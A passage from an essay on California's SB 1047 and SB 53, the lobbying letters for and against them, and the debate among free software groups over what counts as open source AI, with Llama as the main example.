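After the August amendments, the developer of a large open model still had to worry about what strangers did with it. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, still objecting that the bill would hurt open source development "by applying liability to downstream use". Mozilla (2024) was still warning of "serious harms" to the open source ecosystem after the legislature had passed the bill.

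Two less noticed clauses added to the problem. Open source licences usually disclaim liability for what users do, but the final text voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users in return for access. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could trace the actions of a model's derivatives back to those derivatives. That qualification would have mattered a great deal for open weights, because users can remove most identifying marks.

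### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of how people used them, including whether they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules to rest on empirical evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected leaving national security risks to Washington.

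The message does not mention open source or weights. Ng nevertheless celebrated the result in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and thanked Yann LeCun of Meta, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, among others, for helping to defeat the bill. They may have influenced Newsom in private, but his stated reasons only partly favor open developers. Like Howard, he preferred to look at how people use AI. But he also complained that the bill left out small models, and a law that covered them would reach many more open developers than SB 1047 would have.

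The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce limits on use once a developer has built a model unsafely. Russell and colleagues had made the same argument about criminals, and Newsom did not answer it in his message. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

### SB 53

Newsom convened a working group on frontier models the same month, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford, who had worked on the marginal risk paper with Kapoor, helped write it. The report recommended transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

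Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Wiener's office presented it as writing into law the voluntary promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold stayed, but the heaviest duties fell on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

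SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If the company in the example published its weights today, it would have to explain how it assessed the danger, and the state could fine it for misleading the public or breaking its own framework. SB 53 would not make it pay for the damage to the grid, so any claim for that would fall under ordinary negligence law, which, as Wiener often pointed out, already applied to AI developers before SB 1047.

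## Letters for and against SB 1047

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 from February 2024, the month Wiener introduced it. People on both sides kept writing to him, the legislature and Governor Newsom until Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Opponents often presented themselves as defenders of open source, but most of their letters were mainly about other issues, usually a developer's liability for what users do or whether a state should regulate AI at all.

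### Opponents who put open weights first

The AI Alliance, the industry group that Meta and IBM had launched the previous December, objected mainly to the bill's effect on open weights. In its May statement, it complained that the bill seemed meant to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". It acknowledged that nobody had yet published a model above the bill's threshold, so, like the safety groups, it was worried about future models. It preferred rules for risky uses of AI. Failing that, it wanted an exemption that open developers could actually obtain, duties that ended where the developer's control ended, and exceptions for open models throughout the bill. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models a developer controls, but he never wrote a general exception for open models. The AI Alliance later argued for a veto, saying that its May concerns remained.

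Meta also wrote to Wiener in its own name. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage the release of open models like Llama, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Transformer reported that an Assembly committee recorded Meta as having "concerns", a milder position than opposition.

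Some prominent researchers made similar arguments. According to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Andrew Ng thought the threat of a lawsuit from the attorney general would be enough to stop big companies from sharing open models with small ones. He also wanted rules for concrete applications rather than "hypothetical risks". Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called the bill "troubling" in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). She feared it would protect the biggest companies at the expense of universities and startups. Bloomberg Law reported that her institute receives money from Google and IBM, which both opposed the bill. Yann LeCun of Meta also opposed it.

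Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese.

In *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, a July 2024 Interconnects post, Nathan Lambert separated two arguments that the bill's opponents tended to combine. The first was that small developers could not afford to comply, an objection people raise to most technology regulation. The second, which he considered more important, was that organisations would be warier of publishing weights if they could be liable for what strangers later made from them. He added that open developers share only models, while a company like OpenAI runs a whole system around its model. A law about models would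 therefore burden open developers more, even though he thought closed systems had probably caused most of the harm so far. Lambert was also struck by who now favoured open weights, listing the Federal Trade Commission, China, leading AI academics and Andreessen Horowitz.

Hugging Face was less hostile to the bill than one might expect from its business. Its researcher Yacine Jernite said that making developers more accountable was in line with the company's earlier positions, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). He objected that the bill's drafters had considered only large companies selling products. He argued that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models, and that regulators learn a lot from them. Mozilla was more worried and still warned against the bill after it passed.

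### Liability, cost and state power

Y Combinator organised the largest letter from startups, in June. Over 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. They objected mainly over liability, arguing that the law should hold people who misuse AI responsible rather than the companies that build it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. They also warned that the shutdown and testing rules could in practice ban open source AI.

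Their most alarming claim was that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false in his July reply, because perjury requires knowingly lying. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered him on 2 August with a more careful version of the claim. It agreed that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but said executives would have to swear to predictions about a model's risks. It expected their lawyers to advise listing every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. That is a fair criticism of the certificates, but an honest mistake would still not have been perjury.

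In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz listed seven faults in the bill, beginning with the burden on startups and ending with open source. It claimed that even early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. It cited several startups that had raised more than that from investors, but the bill's threshold applied to the cost of training one model. A footnote in the letter weakens the claim further. It lists the existing models trained with more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than a third of the bill's main computing threshold, as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and probably OpenAI's GPT-4.

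The firm objected to the advisory committee for open models, which Wiener had offered as a concession. It argued that courts often treat official guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable, so the committee's advice could only add to open developers' duties.

The National Venture Capital Association raised concerns in its letter of 6 August about the cost to startups and a patchwork of state and federal rules, but did not mention open source (NVCA, 2024). It quoted the requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities, which Wiener had replaced two months earlier.

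One of its opening sentences, which warns of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation, California's economy and American leadership, also appears almost word for word in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. Both letters then raise concerns about California's budget deficit and its dependence on capital gains taxes. The overlap suggests that the two groups shared a draft or that one copied the other, so their letters are not really independent judgements.

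The R Street letter objected over open weights in the last of its four points. The signers conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but they expected it to phase out open models near the frontier. They added that open models had been essential to AI safety research. In March, R Street had signed Mozilla's joint letter on open weights alongside civil liberties groups.

By the end of August the opposition's emphasis had changed. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) has eight signatories, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, and does not mention open source. The groups acknowledged that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith, but still wanted a veto because the bill regulated how companies develop models rather than how people misuse them. They also wrote that many academics at leading universities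 opposed the bill, citing an analysis by Context Fund, one of the eight groups.

The big business associations had argued from the start that AI safety was a federal matter. In March, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote to the legislature that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. When CalChamber asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, it complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". By then the bill required only reasonable care, which makes culpability the main question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work. On 30 August, a group of technology associations led by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) warned that the bill would weaken national security.

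On 21 August, a week after the main amendments, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill for the same reason as the business associations. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that only the federal government had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that state agencies would compete with it for scarce staff. He mentioned open source in only one sentence, saying that federal authorities should also decide the balance between open and closed models. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state enforcement but not to what the bill required of developers.

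Google's formal position was "oppose unless amended", and IBM was fully opposed. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. In June, Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, had written that the bill would hold back innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024).

Microsoft told KQED that it had not taken a position on the bill, although The Markup mentions its letter to lawmakers alongside the critical ones from Meta and Google. Robyn Hines, who handled the company's relations with state governments, wrote that it would prefer federal legislation but would keep working with Wiener. Transformer, however, included Microsoft among the companies that were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were.

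### Members of Congress

The most detailed letter from a politician came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, whose district is in Silicon Valley. In her letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to base liability on. She thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical disasters while discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images were already hurting people. She also expected companies to stop publishing models if they were liable for other people's misuse.

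Lofgren cited Kapoor and colleagues to argue that there was a lack of evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. She also cited NTIA's new report, which advised against restricting open weights yet. Wiener had appealed to the same researchers' idea of marginal risk, but their method required evidence before restrictions, which helped Lofgren more because there was little evidence in 2024. She conceded that open models might one day be dangerous enough to justify the bill's precautions.

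Her argument about shutdowns was weaker. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build on a model whose developer could turn it off at any time. But the shutdown requirement in the July version of the bill covered only copies the developer controlled, and customers of closed models already take that risk.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was trying to act.

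The table shows how much open weights mattered in the main letters against the bill.

| Opponent | Main objection | Place of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance (May) | The rules would stop open release | Central |
| Meta (June) | The bill would deter innovation and the release of Llama | Central |
| Y Combinator and about 140 startups (June) | Users should answer for misuse | Secondary |
| Andreessen Horowitz (2 August) | Burden on startups, criminal penalties, new liability | Last of seven faults |
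| NVCA (6 August) | Cost to startups, conflict with federal rules | Absent |
| Lofgren (7 August) | Too little evidence for the bill | Prominent |
| OpenAI (21 August) | Washington should regulate | One sentence |
| R Street Institute and seven others (27 August) | The bill regulated development, not misuse | Absent |

### Who supported the bill

The bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was worried about catastrophe; Encode Justice, which organises young people who want AI regulated; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic fairness. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) has the fullest list of their allies. It includes over 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, over 100 youth leaders and more than 180 artists, mostly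 from Hollywood. The unions on the list included SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, SEIU, which represents service workers, and the Iron Workers. Other supporters included the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation.

The sponsors somewhat overstated this coalition by counting as members the California legislature and the 77 percent of voters who had supported the bill only in a poll. More than 4,000 people had also phoned the governor's office in September to ask him to sign.

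Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were the best-known academic supporters. In an open letter quoted by KQED, four prominent experts called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risks. Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, also supported the bill. Creative Commons had helped write the 2023 paper asking the EU to regulate open developers less strictly, so support for sharing culture and code did not determine a person's view of SB 1047.

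Some staff at AI companies disagreed with their employers about the bill. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed the most powerful models might soon pose "severe risks". Two former OpenAI researchers had already written a letter criticising the company's opposition, as DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported. The total of 120 does not separate current employees, who had more to lose by signing, from former ones.

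CalMatters (2024) reported that Elon Musk supported the bill, although he had founded xAI, which was building large models. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) described the "odd political coalitions" the bill had produced, in which Musk sided with unions and social justice groups, and Pelosi and Khanna sided with Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter.

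### What safety researchers shared with unions and youth groups

People who feared human extinction and people who organised supermarket workers could both support SB 1047 without agreeing on what AI would do. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that supporters did not have to believe in an AI that "wakes up and kills everyone". They could instead be worried about hackers shutting down the power grid.

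The bill's whistleblower protections gave AI workers a direct stake in it. Existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal acts, but many of the dangers that AI researchers discussed were legal. Under SB 1047, workers could have reported a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, supported the bill partly for this reason. He told The Markup that it would have prevented, or led somebody to report, a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Protection from retaliation is also a familiar cause for unions, which may help explain why the idea spread so easily.

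In June, Kokotajlo had signed a public letter with more than a dozen current and former AI company employees. They described risks ranging from deeper inequality to "human extinction". The California State Assembly's privacy committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with that passage, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helped expand the bill's whistleblower protections.

Supporters also shared a distrust of large technology companies. ParentsTogether Action (2024) wrote to Newsom that parents were always "playing catch up" with new threats to their children, such as social media and gun violence. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said companies were fighting the bill because liability was "alien to tech", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the industry's money. These groups wanted AI developers to answer for their products as other manufacturers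 do.

Open weights played little part in the support for SB 1047. The sponsors' statements on the veto do not mention open source, and a union or a parents' group could support the bill without having an opinion on whether Meta should publish Llama. Some of the bill's academic supporters, including Russell and Hinton, did have opinions on that question.

### How Anthropic changed its position

Anthropic was the only large AI company to move towards the bill. Goldman reported that in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that it was too early for such regulation and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the bill as it stood but would support it if lawmakers adopted all of the company's amendments.

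Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies that caused a catastrophe rather than prescribe how to prevent one. Under its proposal, any company that spent over $100 million training a model would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what was in it. The state could act against a company that lied about its plan. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked lawmakers to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, remove the rules about cloud customers, narrow the whistleblower protections, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

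To explain why developers should be liable at all, Anthropic imagined a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. No court would blame the laptop's manufacturer, which had no way to prevent the attack. But Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so the developer has a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them. The argument is weaker for open weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. A developer of an open model could meet the duty only by checking before release that the model was harmless without its refusals. Anthropic did not discuss this problem in either letter.

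Wiener's August amendments met several of these requests and cut back the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but left the cloud rules and the 72-hour deadline unchanged. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". It still worried that the auditing rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

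Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign SB 1047. The sponsors accurately reported its view as "good on balance" but left out the company's doubts. Anthropic was also an awkward ally for the employees and unions, because it still called the whistleblower protections "overly expansive" and open to abuse. It endorsed the 2025 successor bill much more clearly, and Anthropic (2025) said that bill reflected the lessons of SB 1047.

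### Did closed companies want to shut out competitors?

Andreessen's bootlegger theory from 2023 became a common argument against the bill. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, collects opponents' statements. One, from a group called Freedom with AI, calls the bill a "play for regulatory capture" by large companies whose closed models are ahead, meaning that those companies would bend the rules to serve their own interests. Other opponents looked at the safety groups' money. Garry Tan, head of Y Combinator, dismissed the supporters as "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to that movement, had paid for the Center for AI Safety's work. This funding is good evidence that the sponsors sincerely feared extinction,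 but not that they were working for OpenAI.

OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were behind it. After OpenAI announced its opposition, the post *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* challenged critics to withdraw their claim that the bill would give OpenAI and other large companies a permanent monopoly. It also asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal law. Kwon's letter suggests that it might not. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, none of which would have made the company liable for anything. As he described them, they would back the new federal AI safety institute, share research computing and teach people about AI.

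The June 2024 version of the bill also contained provisions that a cartel would not want. It would have required developers who sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. Anthropic asked lawmakers to delete the pricing rule. The bill would also have required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

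Anthropic is the best remaining candidate for a company that favored the bill out of commercial self-interest. It told Newsom that the bill was a feasible burden "for companies like ours" and that some rivals had still not adopted safety policies like its own. But several of the amendments it proposed would have helped smaller competitors. It wanted the state to be able to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and it wanted to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. It fought to keep developers liable for catastrophes that other people cause with the developers' models, the part of the bill that publishers of open weights feared most, though it may not have thought much about those publishers.

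Andreessen Horowitz was right that the same duty was harder on open models, because nobody can recall published weights. A rule can therefore favour closed companies even if they lobby against it. Supporters of the bill could answer that this was the right result if the danger was real, because being unable to recall weights also makes releasing them riskier.

### Did large companies hide behind startups?

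Wiener's side accused the bill's opponents of serving large AI companies. Transformer observed that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator spoke for "the little guy" while both owned stakes in OpenAI and the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz had also set up a website that gave voters a form letter to send to their representatives. Chamber of Progress (2024) argued in April that the bill favoured existing models at the expense of startups, but Transformer named it among the trade groups that connected large AI companies to the opposition.

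The accusation is partly right. Very few startups could have trained a covered model, and some startups supported the bill, including Notion, which builds software on large models, and Imbue and Magic, two smaller AI developers. The investors also kept repeating claims about jail and startup costs that did not match the text of the bill.

Large companies also opposed the bill openly. Bloomberg Law reported that their trade associations had opposed it since February, while the startups became vocal only in May. Google, Meta, IBM and OpenAI then took positions under their own names. OpenAI's Kwon quoted Lofgren's letter on the Bay Area's economy and on companies leaving the state, but he left out her defence of open models and did not use the open source argument himself.

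The startups' worry was also reasonable. Many of them built products on Llama, and if Meta had decided that publishing its next model was too risky, they would have lost access to it even though the bill didn't cover them. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI companies as well as OpenAI, so it also stood to lose money if startups were hurt. Meta's and the startups' interests coincided here, and neither needed to deceive the other.

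The letters don't include what companies said in private. When the Assembly passed the bill, Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on it. Nobody has to publish what lobbyists tell the governor's office.

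## Free software groups and the meaning of open source AI

Many opponents of SB 1047 said they were defending open source, and several named Meta's Llama as a model at risk. But the Open Source Initiative had said since July 2023 that Llama did not meet its definition of open source. The Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy, which hold stricter views, agreed about Llama but later disagreed with the Initiative over what would make an AI model open source.

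### The four freedoms

Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to support GNU, his project to write an operating system that its users could control. The foundation considers a program free, whatever its price, if users are free to run it for any purpose, study and change it, share copies, and share their changed versions. To study and change a program, users need its source code, the text that programmers write and read. A company that releases only the compiled program, the version a computer runs, has not given users these freedoms.

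Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and, if the licence allows, share it. Studying it is harder, because the weights do not show which texts the developer used for training or how the developer filtered them. In a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open source developers, the Free Software Foundation (2025) argued that users also need the training data, because further training cannot remove a bias and they would have to retrain the model from scratch. The speakers were unsure of this and later listed it among their open questions.

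Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group for organisations' open source offices, include the counterargument that thousands of altered versions of Llama show that people can change a model without its data or training code. That is true of fine-tuning, but it does not help a user who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. Even with the data and code, though, very few organisations could afford to retrain the largest models from scratch.

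In an August 2023 message to a GNU mailing list, one writer said it did not matter much whether weights are data or something closer to a compiled program. The writer argued that weights help control what the system does, so developers ought to release them under a free licence, but had not heard of any who did.

### The Llama licence

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in July 2023. The Open Source Initiative welcomed the release in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* but asked Meta to correct the description. An open source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work, but Meta's licence limited commercial use for some users and prohibited a list of purposes.

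The Open Source Initiative objected on principle to banning particular uses, even ones that sound like things nobody should want to allow. It argued that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and that Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence did not limit where people could use it. Meta's policy ruled out uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances, some of which might be very beneficial. The group objected even to requiring users to obey the law, because laws conflict and some are unjust.

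Amanda Brock, head of the British open technology group OpenUK, was less critical of Llama 2. She accepted that its licence was not an approved one but called the model "a significant release of Open Technology", according to Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*.

Free software groups object to forbidden uses, which also separates them from people who hope to prevent harm through licences. Some academics promote "Responsible AI" licences, which prohibit uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. The Free Software Foundation considers these licences nonfree and unethical. It also complains that the licences do not require developers to provide the training inputs, settings and source code that users need, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. Holly Elmore protested outside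 Meta's office because she thought the company gave people too much control over Llama, while free software groups thought it gave them too little.

The Free Software Foundation reviewed the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025 and concluded that people should not use the licence or any software released under it. Slashdot quoted the foundation's complaint that the licence claimed powers for Meta that only elected governments should exercise. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* agreed with the review and added that the newer licences shut out people in the European Union without explanation. The initiative asked its supporters to press Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun to change the terms.

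### The Open Source AI Definition

A licence with no forbidden uses would have resolved this complaint but left open what else a developer must publish. The Open Source Initiative tried to settle that question in its Open Source AI Definition, released in the last week of October 2024.

The Open Source Initiative's older definition, for software, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the same group, is meant to set an equivalent requirement for AI. Developers must provide the weights, the code they used to process the data and train the model, and "data information", which InfoQ (2024) reports must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to anyone who wants to describe only the weights as open source.

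Developers therefore do not always have to publish their training data. The initiative explained that they must share all the data they legally can, but a company that trained a model on private medical records could describe the records instead of releasing them. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) reports that Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, said even this was more than many supposedly open developers provided. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton also endorsed the definition.

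The initiative had made a serious mistake, according to Bradley Kühn, a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that takes action against companies that break free software licences. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) argued that the public must be able to reproduce a system, which is impossible without the training data. He blamed the initiative's belief that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it. In his view, this gave too much influence to companies that stood to gain if their products qualified.

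Kühn also thought it was too early for a definition. When the initiative published its software definition in 1999, people had been using and arguing about free software for well over a decade. In 2024 it had only a few years of large language models to examine. The initiative said it had to act before companies took over the term, but Kühn pointed out that it had never secured a trademark on "open source", so it could not stop Zuckerberg from doing so. He expected that nobody would be able to tighten the definition once companies relied on it. He announced that he would run for the initiative's board to have it repealed and reissued as recommendations.

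Kühn wrote that he had worked for thirty years to keep free software activists publicly aligned with the more business-minded open source groups. Until that day, he could say that anything the initiative called open source gave users all the rights they deserved.

The Open Source Initiative later complained that a couple of unnamed critics were confusing their objections to the definition with Meta's misuse of the term, thereby "supporting Meta's open washing efforts". So each side accused the other of helping large companies. Llama fails the definition, which counts against Kühn's version of the charge, and according to the OSPO Alliance slides, none of the leading commercial releases meets it. But Kühn was right that a company could meet it without publishing all its data.

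### Stricter views

The Free Software Foundation announced on 22 October 2024 that it had a working group on the question. Its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), which has more than 230,000 readers, gave the foundation's preliminary position that both the training data and the scripts for processing it must respect the four freedoms. The same issue summarized Kühn's attack on the Open Source Initiative's definition. At FOSDEM, the foundation's staff said that they respected the initiative's work but were "not supportive of their conclusion".

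The hardest case for the foundation is a useful model trained on data that nobody should publish. A FOSDEM audience member asked about software that detects images of child sexual abuse, which developers have to train on such images. The foundation says such a model is not free, but that using it may still be right. It gives the example of medical diagnosis, where it calls using a nonfree system potentially "ethically excusable", according to FOSS Force (2025). Its staff did not want an "almost free" category because they thought it would remove the pressure to find a better solution. They also warned against basing the standard on large language models, since the data for many smaller systems is easy to publish.

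The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), published six days before Kühn's post, describes an ideal programming assistant whose software, weights and training data would all be public under free licences. The committee behind it stressed that this was a goal and not a definition, and that no system then available came close. The ideal assistant would also help to write only free software. A licence with this restriction would violate the first of the four freedoms, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Kühn was unsure whether public, freely licensed training data was the only acceptable answer and expected the question to take at least a decade to settle.

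Debian is the Linux project whose guidelines were the basis for the 1999 software definition. In 2025, its volunteers discussed a stricter rule than the initiative's, but they had withdrawn the proposal by May. In *Back to basics*, pabs (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, argued for strictness. Free software tries to put the person who receives a work on nearly equal terms with its author, pabs argued, and that person needs the training data to be on such terms.

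Governments have since moved partly towards the strict view. In May 2026 digital ministers from the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary developed with the Open Source Initiative. According to a Hacker News summary by the user jomaris, the vocabulary reserves "open weights" for models under an open source licence, so Llama would only be "weights available".

| Body | What a developer of open or free AI must do with training data |
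|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative (2024) | Describe it in detail and share what the law allows |
| G7 ministers (2026) | Publish it unless that is legally or technically impossible |
| Free Software Foundation (preliminary) | Publish all of it on terms that respect the four freedoms |
| Software Freedom Conservancy (an ideal) | Identify all of it and publish it under a free licence |

### Who controls open models

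Some academics thought that even full disclosure would leave the largest companies in charge. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this case in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, published in *Nature* in November 2024. A few firms can train large models, and the same firms rent out the computers that run them. After examining who owns these resources, the researchers concluded that openness alone does not redistribute those firms' power.

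Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, tested the argument that people can run open models on their own machines without renting anything. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to do this. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023, weeks after Meta's first LLaMA model came out. Meta's software was written for an expensive Nvidia graphics card, while Gerganov's ran the model on an ordinary computer by storing the weights less precisely.

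The researchers collected all 7,681 pull requests (proposed code changes) that the project had accepted by March 2026. They sorted these by the part of the program each one changed and by the author's employer, then compared the results with companies' public statements. The share of accepted changes written by people with no company affiliation fell from about 65 percent in the early months to about 30 percent by 2026.

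Volunteers and the core team maintained the code for Nvidia's own system, and Nvidia's engineers wrote little of it. From late 2024, Nvidia's engineers became very active on Vulkan, an alternative meant to work with any maker's graphics cards, and by 2026 they were writing about half of the changes to it. One change added a feature that works only on Nvidia cards, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers could follow.

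Companies that publish models did much less. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical owner had contributed none, and owners did 6.7 percent of the work. Most of the rest came from the core team and people whose employer was unknown. In February 2026 Gerganov and his team, who maintain the program, became employees of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The program, a main tool for running those models, is still free for anyone to copy.

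The study gives good evidence about who does the work, but weaker evidence of "capture", the researchers' word for what has happened. The number of changes made by individuals may not have fallen even though their share has, and a count of changes does not measure influence. Nvidia's customers benefit when its engineers improve the program. Lee and colleagues did not accuse Hugging Face of restricting anything, and they said it had turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly so that no single investor could dominate it. If Hugging Face did become restrictive, others could continue developing the code, though they would need money to pay maintainers. Widder also co-wrote the 2024 article, so the study extends his argument more than it independently confirms it.

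The researchers' remedies differ from those of both camps in the weights dispute. They want public money for maintenance, a Federal Trade Commission investigation into dependence on one company's file formats, and a rule requiring developers of large open models to supply tested code for running them on at least one system other than Nvidia's. These measures would not limit the publication of weights, but they would give Meta new duties.

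### Why they still sided with Meta

The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling its Llama models open source. The dispute with federal and California policymakers was about whether a company may publish a model at all. A group can believe that Llama is mislabelled and still believe that Meta should be free to release it.

The initiative also had a direct interest in any legal limit on publishing weights, because its definition requires developers to publish them. Such a limit would affect the most open projects as well as Meta, and many of those projects belong to non-profits or universities with less money for lawyers.

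The Open Source Initiative also sees value in open weights. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that weights let people adopt a model without depending on one supplier, although weights alone are not enough to use, study, share and modify it fully. This is why the initiative could ask NTIA in 2024 to encourage open source AI while still pressing Meta about its licence. In August 2026, when Washington was considering trade blocklists and executive orders aimed at open weights, the initiative's director, O'Brien, again defended them. *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026) argued that restrictions would not make foreign models disappear and would hurt startups and small teams before the big laboratories.

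Corporate sponsorship may have made the alliance easier. O'Brien's newsletter lists Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Amazon's cloud business as sponsors, while individuals provide over 95 percent of the Free Software Foundation's income. However, the sponsors did not all agree, since Google had told NTIA that some future weights might have to stay private.

### Who stayed out of the letters

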